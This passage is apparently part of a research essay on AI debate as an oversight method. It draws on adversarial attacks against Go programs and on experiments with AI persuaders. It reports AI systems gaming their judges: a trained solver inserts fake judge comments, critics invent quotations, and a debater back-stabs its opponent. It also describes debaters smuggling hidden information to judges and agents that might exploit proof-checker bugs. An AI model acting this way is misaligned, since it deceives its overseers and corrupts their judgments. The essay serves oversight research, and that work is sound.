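| 2022, barred from early passing | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | First ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
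| December 2023, more such training | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with gift positions added | Larger-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Separate ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

Training helped somewhat. The arms-race version lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, whereas the 2022 network, with about 150 times as much search, lost 72% to the first. The defended program also became harder for the separate attacker to beat as the program's search increased. But each version of KataGo mostly learned to handle the rings it had seen. To a human, the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are about as easy to defend against.

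The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, so it might struggle to recognise a ring, which has to be seen as a whole. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength using a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that trains only against an opponent with its own strength and tendencies may never face a ring attack, and so may learn a way of judging groups that works only in other positions.

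This explanation is plausible, but the arms race casts some doubt on it. KataGo faced a different opponent and many rings over those nine rounds, yet it still failed to generalise. Tseng and colleagues therefore say that the training lacks variety and that defences don't carry over well enough to new attacks.

Other areas of machine learning have had the same problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, recounts a cycle in which researchers trained models to resist single-step attacks, others responded with multi-step attacks, and a defence against those was broken too. An attacker needs only one undefended route, and finding it may now take less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack, which needed computationally intensive training and search, with a method called MADRID that looks for a varied set of situations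 in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. However, an opponent who wants to exploit one of these situations still has to steer the game into it.

### How far the lesson carries

KataGo's excellent record against strong opponents did not reveal its weakness to the ring attack, because none of those opponents played that way. A program's results against its usual opponents show how well it judges the positions those opponents produce, but they are a much poorer guide to how it judges positions that someone has deliberately searched for. A player can be far stronger than another overall and still miss things the weaker one sees at once.

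The evidence for this is strong for Go programs and weaker beyond them. The attack worked on several programs, and Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits. But these programs learned in nearly the same way, which may be why they share the weakness. The KataGo case also doesn't show that every strong evaluator has a weakness that someone can find with a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

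While they trained, the attackers could also query KataGo's network a huge number of times, and the version they were trying to beat did not learn from its losses. Both advantages would be hard to get against a person. At 600 visits per move, an attacker that makes 120 moves in a game examines up to 72,000 positions, and KataGo's network has to supply the reply in a large share of them, so a few dozen games are enough to pass a million queries. When KataGo was later trained in response, the old attackers soon stopped winning.

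A human judge can learn during a debate. The judge can ask why a step follows, consult a colleague or come back the next day, and will probably remember being fooled by a similar argument last week. People also seem to generalise better from one explanation of how to avoid the ring attack in Go than KataGo did from training on a great many examples, after which it still lost to the next variant.

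These advantages are smaller if the debaters train against a fixed AI model that stands in for the judge, because they can query it as freely as the attackers queried KataGo. The advantages also depend on the judge learning of mistakes. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell within eight moves of its error, and the capture of KataGo's ring of stones was visible on the board.

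## The argument from board games to debate with a human judge

A Go player who has fallen for a trick finds out, because the stones come off the board or the final count goes the wrong way. A person who judges a debate between two AI systems may never find out. People who worry about AI debate start from that difference and take much of their other evidence from the games. Their argument has five premises:

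1. Training a program to win finds strategies that people don't know.
2. Experts often cannot tell whether such a strategy is good when they see it.
3. Persuasion, like Go, has effective strategies that nobody has tried.
4. Human judges cope with human advocates partly because both know the same tactics and the same answers to them.
5. When one AI debater uses an unfamiliar trick, an equally strong opponent may be unable to make the judge see it.

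If all five premises are true, a debater trained to win could convince a careful judge of false answers even with an opponent present. Only the first two rest directly on evidence from board games.

### From moves to arguments

The games support the claim about training very well. TD-Gammon's opening play, AlphaZero's sacrifices and the ring attack on KataGo all came from programs that learned by winning and losing, and people had underrated these ideas or never thought of them. Debate training would probably be slower. A debater starts as a language model trained on human writing, so like the first AlphaGo it begins with a human prior. Debates also take longer to score. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games were scored automatically by the rules of Go. If a person needed ten minutes to judge a debate, judging the same number would take about 800,000 hours, a year's work for 400 people.

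Irving and colleagues propose to save this time by training a model to predict the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They would test the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates, but that covers only ordinary debates. Training debaters for millions of rounds against a fixed predictor will reward whatever arguments it overrates, as training against a fixed KataGo rewarded strategies involving rings of stones. Some of those arguments would probably fail to persuade a human judge, and others might persuade people too.

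The evidence that experts cannot judge strange moves on sight is more mixed. Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to accept move 37, while John Nunn condemned three of Deep Blue's moves that a much stronger engine also chose. In any case, the judge in an ordinary debate only has to say who won, not rate each statement. Irving and colleagues see a difficulty in versions where the judge would score statements separately, because an amateur who can say who won a game of Go may still not know which moves were mistakes. So the experts' poor record with single moves matters for debate only if deciding who won an argument is more like rating a move than like counting the score of a finished game.

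The games don't show that persuasion has effective strategies nobody has tried. The best reason to expect some is that human persuaders get so little feedback. A lawyer learns the verdict in each case but seldom which sentence produced it. Backgammon experts had better feedback and still kept to an inferior opening play for 30 years. The formula that explains their mistake also gives a rough estimate of how many cases a lawyer would need to detect a better argument. If a way of putting a point raises an advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, the improvement is twice its statistical error only after about 5,000 cases with it and 5,000 without it. No lawyer argues 10,000 cases, but an AI debater in training could argue that many before a model that predicts the human judge's verdicts.

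However, people have been trying to persuade each other for much longer than they have played Go, and with a great deal at stake, so it would be surprising if they had missed any major tactics. Go players could have made much the same argument about Go in 2015. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that four known persuasive tactics, including jargon and length, shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. This suggests that a tactic can keep working long after researchers have named it, but it isn't evidence that undiscovered tactics exist.

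### What judges and advocates both know

When a witness answers a different question from the one the lawyer asked, an experienced judge recognises the evasion, and the opposing lawyer knows to ask again. Judges and advocates know the same tactics, and judges are competent partly because they have seen them before.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) shows such a repertoire growing in tests where people played both the debaters and the judges. It lists the dishonest tactics the team met and the counter it devised for each. Some debaters steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so the team introduced a fixed format in which each side states claims, the other objects, and one objection becomes the subject of the next round. Others made true claims that together gave a misleading impression, so the team let the honest side shift the debate to which answer the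 claims favoured.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. A debater could say something vague early on and later adopt whichever meaning suited it. The solution was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it must either commit to one meaning or risk contradicting what the debater says elsewhere. The opponent can quote any contradiction to the judge.

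Each counter came after one person had used a tactic and another had noticed it. They could notice because the team knew the right answers to the physics questions under debate. When an unfamiliar tactic works on a question nobody can answer, nobody can tell that the wrong side won, so nobody looks for a counter.

The premise about a shared repertoire is plausible, but it supports only part of the argument. Courts also rely on documents, penalties for perjury and appeals, none of which require the judge to recognise a tactic. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a tactic can work even when it is known. In AI debate, the opponent is usually a copy of the same system, so it has probably met the other side's tactic, and only the judge is new to it. The question is then whether the opponent can use that knowledge.

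### Playing the line to the end

Irving and colleagues find Go encouraging for debate. In their view, the opponent can answer a trick without having to explain it, just as two copies of AlphaZero can play on from a baffling move until a novice can count the score. Similarly, an amateur can find out which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching them play a game. The viewer doesn't understand the moves in either case.

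In an argument, playing on means disputing the opponent's reply, then the reply to that, until the two sides disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues tested this with a game. Two people see a photograph that is hidden from the judge, and each may reveal one pixel of it. Suppose it shows a cat, and Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who must maintain that it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the eye and everything around it. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The researchers played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew how to play.

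The debate proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a lie has to be consistent with everything the judge might check, while the other debater needs to find only one inconsistency. The rules put a liar at a further disadvantage, since exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if the opponent has offered several. Debaters also choose their own answers, so no one has to take the harder side by defending a false one.

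"AI Safety via Debate" also proves a theorem in which a simple program that can do only quick checks replaces the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. On its own, the judge can settle only easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as with a sudoku. With two debaters who take turns and play perfectly, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

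Counting prime numbers shows how the judge manages this. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The rules also require her to say how many lie below half a million. She gives the correct figure, 41,538, which commits her to 36,961 in the upper half, where there are really 36,960. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and the error is always in one part or the other. After about 20 rounds a single number remains, which Alice must call prime although it isn't. The judge only has to do a few additions and check whether that number is prime, and Alice could have avoided being caught only by giving the right total at the start.

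### Doubts in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and they devote much of the paper to how debate with real people could fail. One worry is belief bias, in which judges may believe what they already want to believe and rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Another is that, because a debate follows one line of argument, a debater may have to rely on facts that both AI systems accept and the judge does not. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of judges, giving better judges more weight, and training people to judge.

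Irving and colleagues also doubt that judges will be able to follow the debate. In one thought experiment, Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729 is the first mistake in an enormous proof, and Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge knows hardly any of the words. Alice and Bob must argue until they disagree about a single step of logic, and Alice cannot keep moving her objection because she has said where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people can check a logical step that contains terms they don't understand. Some sound arguments may also depend on forms of reasoning that people haven't discovered yet. If debaters admit that they cannot settle such a question, they do little harm, but successful lies "could be disastrous".

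They think one short sentence is unlikely to take control of a judge, so they would keep statements short and rely on the opponent to point out any attempt at manipulation. They acknowledge that this fails if the first successful attempt also frees the system from supervision. They also worry that the scheme trains very capable systems to be convincing. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest may seem an obvious fix, but it makes things worse because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

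A much stronger Alice could also lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Using the same network for both debaters removes this difference in strength, and swapping who speaks first deals with any advantage from the order of turns. However, copies share their blind spots. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to catch lies because neither tells any, and then lose to the first debater that starts lying again. Something similar may have happened to KataGo, if its trouble with rings comes from rarely encountering them in self-play.

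Their last concern is that a losing player may gamble. A Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning, as Lee Sedol's wedge against AlphaGo probably did. A losing debater might gamble on a subtle true argument or on a misleading one. Suppose an honest defence is sure to lose narrowly, while a misleading one wins narrowly 15% of the time and otherwise loses badly. If only winning counts, the misleading defence is better. If the judge instead gives scores from −1 to 1, with 0.2 for a narrow win, −0.2 for a narrow loss and −1 for a bad loss, the honest defence scores −0.2 and the misleading one averages −0.82.

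Barnes and Christiano encountered a version of this with probabilities. If something has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards the better forecast after the event will favour the dishonest debater 98 times out of 100. They changed the scoring to penalise confident mistakes heavily. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one in each of the 98 cases and about 5.3 lower in each of the other two, so honesty scores better on average.

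### A referee that nobody can persuade

In chess and Go, the rules determine the winner, and every trick in the game cases worked on a player. Kasparov resigned a drawn position, AlphaGo answered the wedge badly and KataGo lost its ring-shaped groups, but each game was still scored correctly. AlphaGo could not have won by convincing the commentators that it was ahead. In a debate, the judge picks the winner, so a debater can win by tricking the judge.

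The comparison with Go therefore shows only that strong play on both sides can reduce a question nobody in the audience could answer to one that a weak referee can. For this to help, the referee must answer that last question correctly. A judge usually will if the debate ends in a question about the colour of a pixel or the passport office's processing time. But many debates would end in a question such as whether the evidence of harm outweighs the evidence of benefit, and the judge would have only an impression to go on, formed while following a line of argument that the debaters chose.

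Even in Go, playing out a position reliably shows who is winning only if the players find the best replies. Two copies of KataGo that continue from a position with a threatened ring could both overlook the threat. The novice would then draw the wrong conclusion about the position, even after counting the score accurately.

A debate also changes its human judge, whereas a game of Go leaves the rules unchanged. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse how a debater can influence the judge in other ways while still giving the right answer. Many true arguments usually support the same conclusion, and the debater chooses which to use and how to order and frame them. If the question is whether to interview Eve for a job, and the right answer is yes, a debater can win with facts about Eve's experience or with equally true facts that also make the judge distrust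 another applicant. In the formal version of debate they study, a debater reports a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. While the judge still reaches the right verdict, the debater can adjust each report slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter, and the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Proofs that people cannot read

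Mathematics provided a second case in 2026 of superhuman reasoning that a machine could check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis was the best-known open problem about prime numbers. He published the proof only in Lean, a language in which people or programs write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check down to the basic rules of logic.

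The proof runs to 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge first said a written version would fill over 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

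Nobody could have judged this proof by reading it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day later, based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted every step, and one of them took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

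The judge in the thought experiment about Lemma 23.8 had to check a logical step without understanding its terms, and Lean checks proofs in the same way. The result does not depend on how strange the argument is, how confidently anyone presents it or whether a human would have thought of it. Experts accepted the proof without understanding it. A journalist at Quanta had predicted this, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. They have a point about what mathematicians want from proofs, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

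A mechanical referee checks only the statement it is given. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out the tests that such code needs before anyone relies on it. According to a passage from Buzzard's article quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled. The check is still worth having. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code.

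Translating an argument from ordinary language into a formal proof also causes trouble. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof of a result on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that they do not correspond. The Lean proof can be correct and still not support the written argument. The paper also concludes that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can always do. Debaters could perhaps give formal proofs for the parts of an argument that are mathematics or code, leaving the judge fewer steps to assess, but a question such as whether to interview Eve has no formal statement.

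Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people feared that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. The Lean community responded by encouraging many independent checkers, which works well because different programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

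A panel of human judges may gain much less. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if a trick exploits a weakness they all share, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them.

### Searching for a line that fools the judge

Some invented numbers show how a search for persuasive falsehoods and an opponent's rebuttals pull against each other. Suppose that a fraction p of false lines of argument fool the judge, that a debater tries n lines, and that the opponent answers each with m rebuttals, any of which exposes the trick with probability q. If all of these events are independent, the probability that the search finds at least one line that fools the judge is

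$$1 - \left(1 - p\,(1-q)^m\right)^n$$

If each line of argument has a probability p = 0.1% of tricking the judge, a search of 1,000 lines finds a successful one 63% of the time when there are no rebuttals. Ten rebuttals that each work 20% of the time reduce this to 10%, because only about one trick in nine survives all ten. Searching 10,000 lines raises it to 66%, even with the same rebuttals.

| Lines searched | No rebuttals | 10 rebuttals | 20 rebuttals | 30 rebuttals |
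|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 66% | 11% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 68% | 12% |

On these assumptions the opponent has the easier job, because it needs only about ten more rebuttals to offset a search ten times as large, and rebuttals take little effort to produce. With a mechanical referee, p is practically zero, so searching longer achieves nothing.

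These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, though, on both sides. Variations on one bad argument are hardly independent attempts, so a real search may do much worse than the table suggests. The debater also needs to learn which arguments fool the judge, either from a great many judged debates or from a good model of the judge.

Rebuttals are not independent either. If a judge cannot follow the first explanation of a trick, the tenth will often fail for the same reason. Suppose that one trick in 100 is immune to every rebuttal. If the debater searches 10,000 lines and the opponent makes 30 rebuttals, the debater then has an 11% chance of success, compared with 1% in the table, and further rebuttals cannot lower it below about 9.5%. The share of immune tricks therefore matters more than the number of rebuttals the opponent can make.

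### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can mislead a judge with what they call an obfuscated argument. It is long and contains a few false steps, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

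Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. Quick tests show that it is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of the two statements must be false, but an opponent who could tell which would be well on the way to factoring RSA-2048. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and claims that neither half contains a prime factor.

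The game of counting primes below a million worked because Bob always knew which half contained the error. The theorem ensured this by assuming he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that without that assumption, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters themselves have enough computing power to verify.

They do not think the RSA example would fool a judge, because searching for factors looks so different from running a quick test. But they used a general recipe to build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a related claim that sounds like something an honest person would say, that is probably true if the answer is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. With ten such claims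 and a wrong answer, about five will be false, though nobody can easily tell which. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that could be wrong, so when one side says a flaw is likely and the other says it is unlikely, the judge has no basis for deciding who is right.

Writing out every step and checking them all would settle the matter, but debate is meant to avoid that work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a calculation that a person could check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

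*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks one claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains if this is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the probability is, and human judgement settles the last round.

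Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that they cannot all be true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. So a prover gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

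Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold any dishonest prover to almost no gain on average, with computing power not too much greater than the prover's. An honest prover also wins, but only with an argument that is stable. An argument has stability ρ if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each of its claims is wrong with probability at most ε. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of changing. In a chain of 100 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to sink the whole argument. The estimator can therefore defeat some correct arguments, including many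 that look like mathematical proofs. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, until three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it.)

The computation needed for the guarantee also grows quickly. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The reward that an honest prover can count on also shrinks with each level. With a stability of 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of a point, and the estimator has to be precise enough that its errors don't obscure that reward.

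The proof also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. The protocol handles flaws that neither debater can locate, but the theorem gives no guarantee if a debater knows exactly where the flaw is and cannot get the judge to see it, even when the dispute has narrowed to one small claim.

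## What experiments show about AI persuaders and human judges

In the early experiments described here, AI systems often out-persuaded people and sometimes misled judges, but no researcher reports a winning tactic that people did not already know. The systems won with length, confidence, invented quotations and large numbers of facts. The lack of new tactics is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the systems had little or no training in winning arguments, and researchers who read transcripts can list only the tactics they recognise.

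### Chess with lying advisers

Chess is a convenient small model of the problem because a strong player can advise a weak one honestly or dishonestly, and the game eventually shows how good the advice was. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess program, one to help the player win and one to give deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which kind was advising. Practice with such programs might prepare people for more powerful AI systems.

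In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version in which all the advisers were human. *Deception Chess* is the organiser's account of the first game. Alex, whose rating the organiser put at 800 to 900, played White against a program estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. By the Elo formula, Alex could expect to score about 0.09 points per game without help. Three advisers rated about 1,500 to 1,600 discussed each move with Alex in a group chat. The organiser was the one honest adviser, and the other two secretly tried to make Alex lose.

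Alex won, but much of the advice did not work as its giver intended. One of the liars, Adam, recommended moving the king into the corner, which Alex and both other advisers thought was a terrible move. Adam kept recommending it because he thought an honest adviser would not drop a positional judgement when people who might be lying disagreed. The other liar, who used the name aphyer, wanted to stop Alex from making a queen move that all three advisers thought strong, so made up a risk that the queen would get trapped. Alex played something safer. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

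The honest adviser did no better. At move 30 he recommended a pawn advance that gave up material to reach an ending he thought was won. Everyone distrusted it because it looked like a trap, and Alex won another way. At the end, Alex put 70% on aphyer being the honest adviser. Alex had concentrated on judging moves instead of testing the advisers, and reported that it was much easier to see that a suggested move was good than to find one. That may be true when advisers are 700 rating points stronger, but much less so when the gap is 2,000 points.

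A second game went worse. The player, Max, was new to chess and got confused about the notation. The advisers could hardly discuss lines more than a move or two deep with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser had trouble sounding more convincing than the liars. On move 22, one liar suggested capturing a rook in the corner with a knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. His opponent then took his queen and soon won. Max said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying, although he had thought there was only one liar.

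The organiser never got past two games, which is very little evidence, but they illustrate how much depends on the weak player's ability to follow a line. One reader commented that chess may be a poor test because, given significant time, the advisers can play the game out. Irving and colleagues found Go encouraging for the same reason. Max had neither the time nor the skill to follow a game played out this way. Another reader concluded from his defeat that debate fails once the gap in ability is too large, because the judge can then follow only general rules.

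A later controlled version replaced the people with AI agents. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four copies of one model discussed and voted on each move against a chess engine, while one of them secretly argued for weak moves. An evolutionary search improved the liar's instructions by combining settings such as its persona and the way it undermined the best move. Against unsuspecting teammates, the improved liar turned a typical advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of nearly three. Warning the team undid most of the damage, but it also made honest agents accuse each other in games with no liar. Because the researchers chose which settings the search could vary, it was more likely to find better combinations of familiar tactics than new tactics.

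### Debates in front of people

In the early experiments that favoured debate, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better after debates than after consultancies, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who can quote the obscured passage is a good defence against this. Debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

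Khan and colleagues (2024) found in a similar setting that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised to be more persuasive. This contradicts the prediction from board games, at least for judges who lack only information. When debaters and judges have the same information, results have been mixed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 human judges, without hiding anything from them, on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. None were experts on the topics. For each question, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

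In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) were right before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's final accuracy was only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The group had also started unusually low, since the others all began between 50% and 52%, and a group that happens to guess badly the first time will tend to do better the second time even without help.

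The evidence that debate helps is stronger if we add the judges who read a debate before discussing it with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, and accuracy for the two groups together rose from about 47% to 61%. Debate probably helped, but about four judges in ten still chose the false statement when an equally capable opponent was arguing against it. Discussing the question afterwards barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was a useful signal, since judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgements were that confident.

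The team did not train the debaters to win, so the wrong verdicts presumably came from ordinary arguments. Worryingly, when three copies of the same AI model judged a debate and discussed it, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, but with only three judges per panel, the difference between the two kinds of panel could easily be chance.

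In a detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, four known rhetorical tactics together shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 points. Each of the 369 participants read a debate between two AI debaters, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers gave one side extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an anchoring first impression. Each tactic had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm any single tactic's effect. The sample also favoured debates in which manipulation worked, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models and had pushed none the other way.

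Only 30% of participants correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% named the tactic. Those who identified the side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may therefore protect a judge, though the participants who noticed may simply have been more careful readers.

The order of speakers seems to have mattered at least as much as the tricks. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was close to 52%, and which side was right hardly affected the verdicts. However, there were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the same two every time, so the order effect could partly be a difference between the stories. The cases were also hard, because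 the innocent suspects were the ones whom readers of the original mysteries had most often thought guilty. This makes it less surprising that the truthful side had little advantage.

### What training to win teaches a debater

An AI system would need to practise winning arguments many times to find something like move 37 in an argument. The first training experiments were modest. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used self-play to train models to debate questions about stories. The models had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

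Training without an opponent has gone less well. Developers train many chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues showed that this can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. A later experiment produced a similar effect with an AI judge that had no answer key. As a model trained on school maths problems, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Models from other families also accepted many of the wrong answers, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of them. Making the judge work out its own answer before seeing the model's reduced wrong acceptances from 72% to about 1%. But this requires a judge that can solve the problem, and debate is meant for questions that the judge can't solve.

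Kenton and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether adding an opponent helps when a weaker model is the judge. They trained a Gemini model on competition maths problems and rewarded it according to a weaker Gemini model's verdicts. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which won whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge itself was not trained, and neither the judge nor the training process used the correct answers.

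Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver stopped most of these behaviors. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the right answers.

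The critic raised some good objections, such as pointing out skipped steps, but it also learned to quibble over details like whether a number should be real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to make up quotations from the solver, falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and write in bold and capital letters. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

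These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The researchers then set a cap of between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead debaters to trick the judge unless something restrains them, but they admit that a short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

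Another team trained an AI solver and an AI critic to debate school competition maths, with a much smaller AI model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers call this a back-stab. Nobody had told the critic to do this, so it is the closest these experiments come to a tactic discovered in training. But people already know this kind of tactic, and the detective debates, which borrowed their format from competitive debating, banned new evidence in the last speeches. The solver's accuracy still rose during training, even though the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

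Two further experiments by Kenton and colleagues resemble the case of a debater who sees a flaw but cannot show it. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Either way, the critic could learn to recognise the truth but had trouble learning to convey it, even in mathematics, where arguments are unusually easy to check step by step.

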